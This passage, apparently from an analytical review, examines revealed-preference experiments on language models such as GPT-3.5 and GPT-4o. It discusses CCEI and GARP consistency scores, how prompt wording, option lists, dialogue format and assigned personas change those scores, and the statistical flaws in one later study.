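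If one person in five made one slip of this size, the group's average would fall by about 0.02, which is roughly GPT-3.5's whole lead in the risk domain. Echenique cites a 2018 study by Opatrny, which found that a single observation often accounts for a low CCEI. At temperature 0, a model makes few random errors, though it can still make systematic ones. Part of GPT-3.5's lead may therefore come from fewer random errors rather than more settled preferences. The revision experiment is some evidence against this explanation, but Nitsch and colleagues note that an earlier study did find that revising choices made people more consistent.

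Fatigue is another possible cause. In the experiment with 148 people, 10 said they were very fatigued after the first round of measurement and 29 after the second. Their scores still rose by about 0.04 between the two rounds, so practice seems to have more than made up for tiredness. The Americans had 100 decisions to make, but the domains came in random order, so fatigue can't explain why some domains had lower scores than others.

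Money probably made little difference either. The Americans scored 0.963 on the hypothetical food choices and 0.967 on the social choices, which could affect their pay. An expected value of a few cents per decision is also a weak reason to concentrate. The food domain is the fairest comparison on this point, since the answers earned no reward for either the people or the model, and GPT-3.5 had its largest lead there.

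### Does a higher CCEI mean steadier preferences?

Echenique's example of Alice and Bob showed that two people can have the same CCEI even if one switches between sets of tastes far more often. He also argues that the less stable of two people can have the higher score. His example has four goods and two rounds. A consumer buys only the first two goods in one round and only the other two in the next, and she buys each pair when it is expensive. Her CCEI is about 0.42 if she splits her spending equally between the two goods in each round, and 0.50 if she spends everything on the cheaper one. Echenique measures instability by the distance between her spending shares in the two rounds, and by this measure the consumer who scores 0.50 is less stable.

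That measure is disputable, because in both cases the consumer moves her entire budget from one pair of goods to the other. But even if we call the two cases equally unstable, the CCEI scores them differently. Either way, a difference of 0.08 doesn't correspond to a difference in how much her tastes changed.

A second example shows why subtracting the score of random choosers, as researchers often do, may not make results from different experiments comparable. In each of two rounds, one of three goods costs a tenth as much as the others. A consumer spends 98 percent of her money on good 2 in the first round and 98 percent on good 3 in the second. If good 3 is the cheap one in the first round and good 2 in the second, her CCEI is about 0.2. If the cheap good in the second round is good 1 instead, she has no violation. Random choosers would score the same on both sets of budgets, because the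 sets differ only in how the goods are labeled.

Polisson and Quah's wording and a 2020 model by Paweł Dziewulski both avoid some of these problems. Dziewulski's model treats the CCEI's shortfall from 1 as a limit on how well people can tell similar bundles apart. If that is right, the typical American in the sample overlooked differences worth a few points out of 100, which is about what we would expect from people who prefer round numbers. Under either interpretation, the CCEI does not measure how stable someone's tastes are.

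Echenique recommends reporting several indices. Chen and colleagues did so, and GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the Americans on all four. Using several helps because the indices have different weaknesses. The Houtman-Maks index counts choices and ignores how severe a contradiction is, while the minimum cost index, as *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) explains, responds to both the number and the severity of violations. Because both groups faced the same budgets and the ranking was the same on each index, the model's lead is unlikely to be just a quirk of the CCEI.

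### When people score higher

With the original wording, GPT-3.5's average CCEI over the four domains was 0.024 higher than people's, but this lead reversed when the question changed. With the points-per-unit wording, GPT-3.5's average fell by about 0.15 and people's by only about 0.03, so people outscored the model by about 0.10. With the option-list format, GPT-3.5's average again fell by about 0.15 and people's by about 0.01, so people outscored it by about 0.11.

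The claim that language models are more consistent than people is therefore too broad for this evidence. When prices were given as units per point and participants divided 100 points, GPT-3.5 was slightly more consistent on average than American adults who did the same task. It was less consistent than the adults in the other two formats that Chen and colleagues tested.

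## Why does the same model score near 1 on one wording and much lower on another?

Chen and colleagues drew GPT-3.5's budgets in the same way in all three formats they tried. When they changed only how they wrote the prices or how the model had to answer, its average score fell from almost 1 to about 0.85. A subject with settled tastes for the two goods would buy much the same bundles in every format. GPT-3.5's estimated preferences suggest that it was instead doing something like turning the two numbers in the question into a split of 100 points, which might produce different bundles in different formats.

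### How little a perfect score requires

Two choices contradict each other only if their budget lines cross and each chosen bundle lies beneath the other round's line. The part of a line that lies beneath the other is the end with more A if A is relatively expensive in that round, and the end with more B if A is relatively cheap. With two goods, a contradiction therefore requires the subject to choose more A relative to B in the round where A is relatively more expensive. Any rule that never produces this pattern satisfies GARP, whatever the prices.

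Many simple rules meet this condition:

| Rule | Utility function it mimics | Points on A and B at returns of 0.80 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal points on each good | A × B | 50, 50 |
| Equal quantities of each good | The smaller of A and B | 20, 80 |
| Everything on the cheaper good | A + B | 100, 0 |
| Everything on good A | A | 100, 0 |
| Points in proportion to the returns | √A + √B | 80, 20 |

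The utility functions describe very different tastes. Buying equal quantities would suit someone who needs left and right shoes and gains nothing from a spare. Buying only the cheaper good would suit someone who can't tell two brands apart, and always buying A would suit someone with no use for B. Afriat's theorem asks for a function in which more of either good is always better. The first and third functions fail that condition, but similar functions meet it. For example, one good never cost more than ten times as much as the other in this experiment, so a subject who maximized 11A + B would also spend everything on A.

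Each rule takes one line of code, and a program could follow it without any information about what the goods are. Most of the rules need not be followed exactly. A program that split its points in proportion to the returns and rounded to the nearest five would still pass, because rounding would never make it put more points on a good that had become relatively more expensive. The equal-quantities rule needs more precision because it requires more points on a good as its relative price rises, so rounding can shift the relative quantities in the wrong direction and cause a violation.

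A subject who switches between rules can score below 1 even if either rule alone would score 1. Suppose a subject with 100 points buys equal quantities of goods A and B at prices of 1 and 2, getting 33.3 units of each. At prices of 1.05 and 1.20, the subject spends everything on the cheaper good and gets 95.2 units of A. The second bundle would have cost 95.2 points in the first round, and the first bundle would have cost 75 points in the second. The two choices therefore contradict each other, and the CCEI is 0.952. The Americans who violated GARP in the previous section had similar average scores, so a person could get such a score just by switching between two sensible rules.

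A few simple rules do fail, and the clearest example is spending the whole budget on the more expensive good. When A costs 1 and B costs 2, this rule buys 50 units of B, and when the prices are swapped, it buys 50 units of A. Each bundle would have cost only half the budget in the other round, so the CCEI is 0.50. A subject who wanted the cheaper good but mixed up the two prices would follow this rule exactly, by mistake.

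Following a rule doesn't distinguish a language model from a person, because people use rules too. In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, Halevy and Mayraz (2022) had subjects divide money between assets case by case and also design a simple investment rule. The subjects then chose one of the two methods for further problems, and most chose the rule. In most cases no simple utility function could explain the rule they had designed, and savings in time or mental effort did not account for their preference for it. The score depends on whether the rule gives the same bundles when the question changes.

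### GPT-3.5's estimated preferences

Chen and colleagues summarized each subject's choices with two numbers, the weight α and the curvature ρ from the utility function in the previous section. The weight is placed on money today in the time domain, on one's own payment in the social domain, and on meat in the food domain. In the risk domain it is placed on the better of two equally likely outcomes, and a value of 0.5 means that the subject treats both outcomes alike.

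The curvature describes how the subject responds to prices. When it is near 1, the subject spends everything on the cheaper good. When it is 0, the subject spends a fixed share of the budget on each good, and when it is a very large negative number, the subject buys the goods in nearly fixed proportions. With a weight of 0.5, these three cases are the third, first and second rules in the table above, in that order.

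These are the estimates from pooled choices, which leave out anyone (and any run) with a CCEI below 0.95:

| Domain | GPT-3.5's weight | People's weight | GPT-3.5's curvature | People's curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Social | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

The estimate of people's weight in the time domain has a standard error of 2.849. Since a weight can only lie between 0 and 1, this estimate is almost uninformative. The standard errors of the other estimates are at most 0.028 for people and 0.004 for GPT-3.5.

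Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between GPT-3.5 and people to preferences. In their account, GPT-3.5 is more generous than people, less fond of meat, and closer to the standard theory of choice under risk. But the estimates for GPT-3.5 barely change from one domain to the next, while the estimates for people change a great deal. If each point returns 0.20 units of the first good or 0.80 units of the second, the estimates imply that GPT-3.5 would put between 20 and 24 points on the first good in every domain. They imply that people would put about 19 points on the worse-paying asset, almost nothing on money today, 70 points on themselves, and 42 on meat.

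People differed so much that the pooled human figures don't describe a typical person. When Chen and colleagues estimated the curvature for each person separately, its standard deviation was above 3 in every domain except time. For GPT-3.5's runs, it was between 0.02 and 0.07. In the food domain, the model's weights had a standard deviation of only 0.005 over 100 runs.

### From the estimates to a rule

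GPT-3.5's weight and curvature are both close to one half in all four domains, and these values correspond to a rule that needs no preferences at all. For a subject who maximizes the utility function and buys some of both goods, Chen and colleagues derive the condition

ln(x_A / x_B) = [ln(p_A / p_B) + ln((1 − α) / α)] / (ρ − 1),

where x is the quantity of each good and p its price. If α is 0.5, the second logarithm is 0. If ρ is also 0.5, dividing by ρ − 1 is the same as multiplying by −2, so

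x_A / x_B = (p_B / p_A)².

The points spent on a good are its price times its quantity. Multiplying both sides by p_A / p_B therefore gives the ratio of points:

p_A x_A / (p_B x_B) = p_B / p_A.

A price is one divided by a return, so the right-hand side is the return on A divided by the return on B. The subject therefore splits the points in proportion to the two returns. Conversely, anyone who followed this rule exactly would get an estimate of one half for both weight and curvature.

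The estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 used this rule, but Chen and colleagues do not draw that inference. Their sample replies fit the rule fairly well, putting 70 to 80 points on the cheaper good where the rule gives 80.

The exact rule can also be checked against the appendix, which plots A's share of the total quantity against A's relative price for the 25 choices in each run. If the model had followed the rule exactly, the points in all 400 plots would lie on the same falling curve, with A's share at 50 percent when prices are equal, 20 percent when A costs twice as much as B, and about 6 percent when it costs four times as much. The price response would be exactly −1. The actual averages were slightly weaker, so A's share usually fell as its relative price rose, but not always. Regular rounding can't explain the exceptions because it preserves the order of the shares. The model must sometimes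 have split the points differently when the returns were similar, which also explains why some runs violated GARP.

The rule describes the choices closely but not exactly. Tastes corresponding to √A + √B would predict the same bundles, so analyzing the original choices could not separate the two explanations. A better test would keep the budgets the same and change the numbers displayed.

### The same prices turned upside down

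In the points-per-unit wording, returns of 0.80 and 0.20 dollars per point become prices of 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, so the more expensive good now has the larger number. A subject maximizing √A + √B would still put 80 points on A. A subject that split the points in proportion to the two numbers it saw would put 20 points on A and 80 on B, getting 16 units of each.

Spending points on each good in proportion to its price buys equal quantities of both at any prices. The proportional rule therefore becomes the equal-quantities rule when the prices are inverted. Its price response changes from −1 to 0, while its CCEI stays at 1.

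Chen and colleagues again ran the task 100 times in each domain:

| Domain | Mean CCEI | Runs with a CCEI below 0.9 | Mean price response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.901 | 34% | −0.053 |
| Time | 0.884 | 48% | −0.116 |
| Social | 0.698 | 88% | 0.267 |
| Food | 0.894 | 49% | −0.499 |

The price responses are evidence against settled tastes, which would have kept them near −1. In the risk and time domains they are close to 0, as the misapplied rule predicts. Chen and colleagues describe the plots for this wording as disordered and flatter than the original ones, and equal quantities would produce a flat line. In the food domain, however, the model kept about half of its earlier response to prices, so it can't have been treating prices as returns in every round.

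The low CCEIs need a further explanation, because a program that misread every price in the same way would have scored 1. The model may have read the prices correctly in some rounds and as returns in others. Suppose the true returns are 1.00 and 0.10 in one round, and the model misreads the prices and buys about 9.1 units of each good. In another round, the returns are 0.50 and 0.16, and the model reads the prices correctly and buys 37.9 units of A and 3.9 of B. Each bundle would have cost between 75 and 77 points in the other round, so the CCEI is about 0.77. That is close to the lowest CCEI that a pair of such choices can produce with the returns in this experiment, and most pairs would produce a higher one. A mixture of correct readings and misreadings could therefore produce averages near 0.9.

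Small random errors could do the same, even if they were no larger than under the original wording. If one round has returns of 0.80 and 0.20 and another has them reversed, a model following the proportional rule puts 80 points on the cheaper good each time. Because it starts with far more of the cheaper good, it could shift up to 60 of those points to the more expensive good in both rounds without making its choices inconsistent.

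The equal-quantities rule has no such margin. The model should put 20 points on the cheaper good and 80 on the more expensive one. If it instead puts 15 and 85 in both rounds, the two choices contradict each other and the CCEI falls to 0.81. If it puts 10 and 90, the CCEI falls to 0.63. So errors that would not have affected the score under the first wording can lower it sharply under the second.

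The model may have understood the new wording but had trouble converting the prices when it made its decisions. Chen and colleagues repeated their comprehension questions in this wording, 25 times in each domain, and found no misunderstandings. When asked what 90 points would bring at 1.25 points per dollar, the model wrote out the division and correctly answered 72 dollars. For the actual decisions, the instructions told it to give only the number of points, so it could not write out the calculation. It could use the returns in the original wording directly to choose a sensible split, but in this wording it had to invert both numbers first. If the conversion was the difficulty, letting the model write it out before each decision should have raised its scores, but Chen and colleagues did not report such a test.

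### Habits learned from text

Chen and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which they call speculative. Phrases such as "50-50 split" and "equal split" are common in text about dividing things, and a model trained on that text may default to the midpoint when a question is unfamiliar. They cite a 2023 study by McKenna and colleagues, which traced some language-model errors to the relative frequency of words in the training text. They also mention biases in the data and too little training on text that states prices in this way as possible causes.

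A habit of splitting evenly can't fully explain the lower score, because a model that split evenly in the same way every round would have a CCEI of 1. Its price response would be −1 if it put 50 points on each good and 0 if it split the dollars evenly. The observed price response was close to 0 in two domains. The habit could lower the CCEI only if the model followed it in some rounds and did something else in others. The proportional-rule explanation has the same limitation, but it accounts for the weak price responses without a separate assumption about why the model would aim for equal dollars.

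The sample replies in this wording don't fit either explanation well. Chen and colleagues asked for an allocation and a reason at prices of 1.25 and 5 points per unit, equivalent to returns of 0.80 and 0.20. The model put 40 points into money today and 60 into money in a month, and its stated reason was that it was "betting on the potential to earn more returns in the future". In the social domain, it kept all 100 points for itself. It spent 80 points on meat and 20 on tomatoes, and one reason it gave was that the conversion rate for meat seemed more favorable. None of these allocations splits the points or the goods evenly, and none matches the 20 and 80 that the misapplied rule predicts. The food allocation is what the proportional rule gives when the model reads the prices correctly, and food is also the domain where the model responded most to prices.

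These are single replies to a question that came after practice arithmetic, so they are weak evidence about the 2,500 decisions in each domain. But they suggest that the model had no single fallback. It treated the same two prices in three different ways, whereas under the original wording its replies had all put between 70 and 80 points on the cheaper good.

The social domain is the hardest to explain. Its mean CCEI of 0.698 is slightly below the average of about 0.72 for random choosers on similar budgets, and its price response is positive, which means that the model tended to buy relatively more for whichever person was more expensive to pay. The original estimates are weakly consistent with this. If the prices are inverted, a curvature of exactly 0.5 produces equal quantities, a higher curvature produces a tilt toward the more expensive good, and a lower one produces a tilt toward the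 cheaper good. The social domain was the only one where GPT-3.5's curvature was above 0.5, and the only one where the new price response was positive. But the predicted tilts are tiny, far too small to explain the price response of −0.499 in the food domain.

Switching between fairness and self-interest could lower the score more. Suppose the model splits the dollars equally when the returns are 0.80 for itself and 0.20 for the stranger, so each gets 16 dollars. When the returns are 0.40 and 0.80, it keeps everything and gets 40 dollars. Keeping 40 dollars would have taken only 50 points in the first round, and the equal split would have taken only 60 in the second, so the CCEI is 0.60. Both habits are common in text about sharing money, and the model would score 1 if it stuck to either. The sample reply in which the model kept every point fits this explanation, but one reply is weak evidence.

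A direct test would plot the points the model assigned in each round against the numbers in its prompt. A misapplied proportional rule would appear as a rising line, an even split as a flat line at 50, and switching as two or more separate bands. Chen and colleagues plotted quantities against prices, which mixes these patterns. They also did not estimate preferences for this wording, because the scores were too low to assume that a single utility function explained the choices.

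### Choosing from a list

The option-list prompt did not state the returns. For returns of 0.80 and 0.20, it listed 11 pairs of amounts, from (0, 20) and (8, 18) through to (80, 0), spaced 10 points apart on the budget line. The model had to pick the best pair. To apply the proportional rule, it would have had to work out the returns from the list.

| Domain | Mean CCEI | Runs with a CCEI below 0.9 | Mean price response |
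|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.843 | 51% | −0.589 |
| Time | 0.908 | 32% | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.871 | 33% | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.780 | 55% | −0.533 |

The list of options could account for part of the drop in score. The CCEI assumes that a subject could choose any bundle on or below the budget line, but here the subject could choose from only 11. A subject might fail to choose a bundle that the index counts as affordable simply because it wasn't on the list.

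This effect can't push a score below 0.90 if the subject has settled tastes and always prefers more to less. The options are 10 points apart, so for any bundle that costs 90 points (90 percent of the budget) or less, at least one option on the list contains as much of one good and more of the other. The subject must like the chosen bundle at least as much as that option, and therefore more than the cheaper bundle. Between 32 and 55 percent of GPT-3.5's runs scored below 0.90.

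The scores also varied widely between runs. In the food domain, 45 percent of the runs scored 0.9 or more. The overall mean was 0.780, so the other 55 percent must have averaged between 0.60 and 0.68. The same program, with the same instructions, therefore did well on some lists of budgets and worse than a typical random chooser on others.

Chen and colleagues report many more choices at the ends of the budget line than in the original format. They suggest that "all or nothing" is a common phrase in text that presents a set of options, and that the model tended to choose the first or last one. As with the even split, this habit alone would not lower the score. Always choosing the last option puts everything on A every time, which is perfectly consistent. Always choosing the end that offers the larger amount is consistent too.

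But when choices are all-or-nothing, one mistake can lower the CCEI a lot. Suppose the model's rule is to take the larger amount in every round, but in a round with returns of 0.20 for A and 0.90 for B, it mistakenly takes 20 units of A instead of 90 of B. In another round, with returns of 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, it correctly takes 60 units of B. Those 60 units would have cost about 67 points in the first round, and the 20 units of A would have cost 40 points in the second, so the run's CCEI can be at most 0.67. This would explain how the model could still respond to prices, with estimates between −0.50 and −0.59, while many of its runs scored so low. A run with no reversed choices could score close to 1, and a run with one or two could score below the random average.

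Even the preference for extremes depended on the list of options. With 11 options, the model often chose an end of the budget line. In the practice questions for the time, social and food domains, Chen and colleagues offered just two options, (40, 10) and (72, 2), and in every sample reply the model chose the more balanced (40, 10). For money today and money in a month, its stated reason was that the additional 10 dollars after a month made the total reward more attractive, although that total was 50 dollars and the other option's was 74. In the social domain, it cited "fairness and equality".

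### What the changes did to people

People's consistency also fell in both new formats, but by much less than the model's. Their average CCEI dropped by 0.027 with the points-per-unit wording and by 0.009 with the option list. With all four domains combined, the option-list drop is too small to distinguish from chance, though Chen and colleagues found significant drops in the risk and time domains. The coarseness of the list alone could also explain a drop that small.

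The contrast between people and GPT-3.5 is greater for the response to prices. People's average was about −0.74 under the original wording and weakened only to about −0.70 with points per unit and −0.66 with the option list. GPT-3.5's average weakened from −0.97 to −0.10 with points per unit and −0.53 with the option list. The model responded to prices more strongly than people did under the original wording, but less strongly under the other two.

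This would make sense if people were thinking more about the goods and less about the numbers. Someone who wants as much money as possible, whenever it comes, can look for the larger total in any format. Sharing equally is also possible in any format, although the arithmetic is harder in some. People could also take their time over conversions, and they had a reason to learn how the exchange rates worked because they might otherwise fail a comprehension question. But each person saw only one format, so the experiment can't show whether individuals kept the same tastes across formats. Nitsch and colleagues found low agreement between a graph, a slider and a list, which suggests that people's individual scores, at least, do not carry over well.

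### Coherence and invariance

GARP tests whether choices made under one description are consistent with each other, not whether they would be the same under another description. A subject could score 1 in all three formats and still buy different bundles in each. For example, a program that split points in proportion to the displayed numbers would score 1 in both of the first two formats but buy different bundles in them. To detect this, an experimenter would have to combine choices from different formats and test them as one set. For GPT-3.5, the price responses alone show that the bundles changed.

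*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a later study of several models' portfolio choices, reports the same clear distinction between coherence about economic content and invariance to economically irrelevant features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise describes revealed-preference results for language models as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

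There is only partial evidence on how far newer models share GPT-3.5's weaknesses. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that a list of 21 options lowered the scores of two of the four later models they tested. They did not test the points-per-unit wording, so their results don't show whether it would also lower those models' scores.

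## Does the score depend on the model, the dialogue or an assigned role?

GPT-3.5 scored near 1 in one format and far lower in two others. In 2025, Wang and colleagues gave risk and social budgets to four later models and varied the form of the dialogue, the form of the answer and the role assigned in the prompt. The two large models were GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The two small ones, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, have 8 and 7 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor.

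### Large and small models

In the standard condition, Wang and colleagues presented 25 budgets one at a time and left the earlier questions and answers in the prompt, which is called multi-turn dialogue. The single-turn version put all 25 budgets in one prompt and asked for 25 answers at once. A third condition kept the multi-turn dialogue but had the model pick from a list of 21 allocations. Each model did 100 runs per domain in each condition, with these mean CCEIs:

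| Model | Domain | Standard | Single-turn | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| | Social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| | Social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| | Social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

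The American participants in the study by Chen and colleagues averaged 0.980 for risk and 0.967 for social choices. In the standard condition, a favorable format for the models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than the participants in both domains. Qwen was more consistent in the social domain and tied in the risk domain, while Llama tied in the social domain and was less consistent in the risk domain.

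In the risk domain, Wang and colleagues told the models to find solutions that "maximize your payoff", whereas Chen and colleagues had asked for the solutions the model liked most. The new instruction makes the perfect risk scores less impressive, because a model that takes it literally might put every point on the asset with the higher return, which never produces contradictory choices. But GPT-4o's mean score fell by only 0.004 when the researchers removed the instruction, along with the statement that one round would determine the payoff.

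Random sampling of words doesn't seem to explain the small models' contradictions. Wang and colleagues ran the standard condition at each model's default temperature, which ranged from 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1 for GPT-4o. They also tried temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and none changed any model's score significantly. If Llama was about as inconsistent at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures, its top-ranked answer must have shifted in contradictory ways as the prices changed.

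A second experiment in the same study suggests that the small models had weaker preferences to begin with. It used economic games, such as dividing 100 dollars with another player, and measured how much each model's answers varied over 100 runs. As a share of the permitted range, the average standard deviation was 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama, compared with 0.23 among people. The more a model's answers varied in the games, the less consistent its budget choices were, though with only four models this could be a coincidence.

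The large models' answers in the games were often rigid. GPT-4o always gave the other player 50 dollars, and DeepSeek-V3 always contributed half of its money to a shared project. If the models applied similar fixed rules to the budget tasks, GARP would be easy to satisfy. Wang and colleagues don't report price responses or estimated preferences for those tasks, so we can't tell which rule, if any, produced the near-perfect scores.

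### A "Turing test" for consistency scores

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model's scores could be mistaken for a person's. They drew one CCEI at random from a model's 100 runs and one from the human sample, and compared how likely each was under the human distribution. A model passed if its score was at least as likely as the human one in more than half of 10,000 such comparisons. All four models passed, and simulated random choosers failed.

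This is a weak test because the most common human score is 1. In the risk domain, 70 of the 115 Americans had no violations. A program that scored 1 in every run would tie with those 70 and beat the other 45, so it could never lose a comparison. By this test, it would look more human than an actual person from the same sample, who would pass only about 70 percent of the time because a score of 0.93, for example, loses to a score of 1.

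GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 come close to being that program. They pass the Turing test, even though a comparison of averages easily distinguishes them from people (p < 0.01). The test also uses only scores, so a model would pass whether it kept every dollar for itself or gave every dollar away.

### Earlier answers in the prompt

Putting all 25 budgets in one prompt hardly affected the large models but lowered the small models' averages by 0.10 to 0.25. Qwen's 0.739 in the risk domain and Llama's 0.756 in the social domain are close to what random choosers average on the budgets Chen and colleagues used, which is about 0.72.

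Wang and colleagues summarize the effect of each change of format with a sensitivity score, the share of comparisons in which the average changed significantly. Single-turn dialogue scores 75 percent, or six of eight comparisons, but two of those six changes are tiny improvements by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in the social domain.

A multi-turn dialogue might raise the score because the model can copy its earlier answers. By the tenth round, the prompt contains nine pairs of returns, each followed by the model's own split. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so a model that happened to start by dividing points in proportion to the returns could keep doing so. It might follow a different rule in the next run and still score 1 in both, so it would need no preference that lasted beyond the conversation.

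Copying earlier answers can't be the whole explanation, since a model that writes 25 answers in a single turn can also see its earlier ones. The formats also differ in where the returns appear. They come just before the answer in a multi-turn dialogue, whereas a model writing its seventeenth answer in the single-turn version has to find the seventeenth pair of returns in a long list.

Mixing up rounds could greatly lower a model's CCEI. Suppose a model always puts everything on the asset with the higher return, but mixes up two rounds, one with returns of 0.80 and 0.40 and the other with returns of 0.40 and 0.80. In both rounds it then spends 100 points on 40 units of the asset with the lower return. Each bundle would have cost only 50 points in the other round, so the CCEI for the run is at most 0.50. After one such mix-up, a model with a perfectly consistent rule could score worse than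 a typical random chooser.

Wang and colleagues suggest that single-turn dialogue may support sequential reasoning less, but they did not test this. Comparing each answer with the returns in neighboring questions would show whether the small models mixed up the questions. An experimenter could measure how much earlier answers help by asking about each budget in a new conversation, where the model would have none to copy.

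GPT-3.5's runs partly substitute for that experiment. In the risk and food domains, the runs were so alike that the model must have followed much the same rule in separate conversations. Copying within a conversation can't explain that. Wang and colleagues don't report how alike the later models' runs were.

It isn't certain which dialogue format the GPT-3.5 experiment used. Wang and colleagues classify it as single-turn, while Chen and colleagues write only that they sent the questions "continuously, without interruption". If it was single-turn, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.99 in the same format in which two small models released more than a year later did poorly.

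Wang and colleagues recommend multi-turn dialogue and open-ended answers for future experiments. One reason is that people also make such decisions one at a time, which makes sense when the aim is to compare models with people. Another is that the alternatives lower some models' scores. This reason is more troubling, because choosing the formats in which models do best will make them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

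### Option lists, stakes and examples

The option list also hurt only the small models. It was easier than the list given to GPT-3.5, which left out the returns. Wang and colleagues stated the returns and listed 21 splits of the 100 points, from 0/100 to 100/0 in steps of five. The splits were the same in every round, so a model could apply whatever rule it used for open-ended answers and round to the nearest option.

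The coarseness of the list can't explain the lower scores. When the options are five points apart, rather than the ten used for GPT-3.5, a subject with settled tastes who always prefers more to less would score at least 0.95. With the list, Llama averaged 0.853 and 0.936, and Qwen averaged 0.902 and 0.916, so at least some of their runs contained real contradictions.

In the games, by contrast, a list of 21 options changed the behavior of all four models, and average decisions shifted significantly in 55 percent of the comparisons. An option list can evidently change what a large model chooses even when it doesn't make those choices less consistent.

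Wang and colleagues also multiplied the returns by 10, 100 and 1,000. This had no substantial effect on three of the models, but Qwen's mean CCEI in the risk domain fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802. In the social domain, it fell from 0.994 to 0.991, 0.968 and 0.935. All but the first of the social declines are significant.

Economists usually expect higher stakes to make people more careful, if they have any effect. A subject who became more cautious with large sums would still have no reason to become inconsistent, because every round in a run had the same multiplier. Relative prices also stayed the same, so the same splits of the 100 points would have earned the same CCEI. Qwen must therefore have split its points differently when a return of 0.47 dollars became 470 dollars. Wang and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. Qwen may have handled whole numbers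 differently from decimals.

The standard prompt included a worked example in which a subject puts 90 points on a return of 0.80 and 10 on a return of 0.20. Removing the example did not significantly change scores in the risk domain. In the social domain, where the example has the subject keep the 90 points, GPT-4o scored slightly higher without it and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen scored lower. These mixed results don't support any one explanation, though a model might treat such an example as a hint about how to divide the points.

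### Do roles make a difference?

A persona is a role or demographic identity that the prompt assigns to the model. People's consistency varies somewhat with age, income and education, so a model that imitated different people well should also vary. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing "human decision maker" in GPT-3.5's system message with a demographic persona: a man or a woman, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, or an Asian or African American person. None of these changes affected the consistency scores, the price responses or the estimated preferences.

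Chen and colleagues interpret this as reassuring evidence that the quality of GPT-3.5's decisions doesn't depend on the user group. It could equally mean that the model ignored the role. In Harbaugh and colleagues' experiment with snacks, only about a quarter of the second graders had no violations. GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent in the role of a young child and had the same tastes as in the role of an elderly person, so it didn't imitate a child convincingly. Chen and colleagues also suggest that developers' efforts to prevent offensive answers may have made models less responsive to demographic information.

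Wang and colleagues tested the same eight demographic personas on their four models and added occupations, such as mathematician, each with a list of the job's tasks. Testing all 14 personas on each model in two domains gave 112 comparisons. None showed a significant change in CCEI after correction for the number of tests.

The same kinds of personas did affect the games, significantly changing 36 percent of the average decisions. Occupations changed more of them (48 percent) than demographic identities did (26 percent). Personas most often had a significant effect on the smallest offer a model would accept from another player (52 percent of comparisons) and least often on contributions to a shared project (12.5 percent).

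The later models therefore didn't simply ignore their roles. A persona can change a model's tastes without making its choices less consistent. It is unclear whether that happened in the budget tasks, because Wang and colleagues report only the scores, not the chosen bundles. The prompts also differed, using "decision maker" in the budget tasks and "helpful assistant" in the games.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports the opposite result for expert roles. Wen used o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, and created a biotechnology expert, an economist and a "basic" agent without a specialty. Wen describes the experts as trained for their fields, but the method consisted of giving the same model different written instructions. Each agent did 100 runs of 25 rounds, dividing 100 points between two products. Wen compared the results with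 figures attributed to Chen and colleagues for people and GPT-3.5:

| Subject | Runs | GARP violations | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 347 | 50 | 0.960 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 3 | 0.873 |
| Basic agent | 100 | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent (second version) | 100 | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 100 | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialization makes a model less rational, and Andrews cites the study as showing that expert roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP. The violation counts don't support this conclusion. The experts should be compared with the basic agent, not with GPT-3.5, which is a different model. The basic agent had 99 violations, more than the biotechnology expert and one fewer than the economist. A second basic agent had 70, and Wen doesn't explain what changed. The two agents with no specialty therefore differ by 29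 violations, almost as much as the 30 between the better of them and the economist.

The experts' mean CCEIs are much lower than the basic agents', but these figures also have problems. If the violations are counted over 100 runs, as the table suggests, at least 97 of GPT-3.5's runs had none. Each of those runs scores 1, so the mean must be at least 0.97, but the table gives 0.873. Chen and colleagues actually reported means of 0.997 to 0.999.

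By the same reasoning, at least 12 of the biotechnology expert's runs scored 1, which leaves an average of about 0.008 for the other 88. Scores that low are impossible with the returns in the original experiment, where the highest return was ten times the lowest. A bundle that cost 100 points in one round would have cost at least 10 in any other, so the CCEI could not fall below 0.10.

Wen may have meant the average number of violations per run, which would make the figures possible. But the expert's mean of 0.127 would still be barely above the minimum and far below what random choosers get. A role that merely distracted the model would push its score only toward the random average, so scores this low suggest either systematically backwards choices or a scoring error. Wen describes the answers as either quantities or shares of the budget, and confusing the two could make some consistent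 choosers look inconsistent.

Another column adds to the doubts. Wen describes it as the correlation between each subject's decisions and people's decisions, but the value for people is -0.75, which would mean that people strongly disagree with themselves. That value is close to the average price response that Chen and colleagues found for people, so the column is probably mislabeled.

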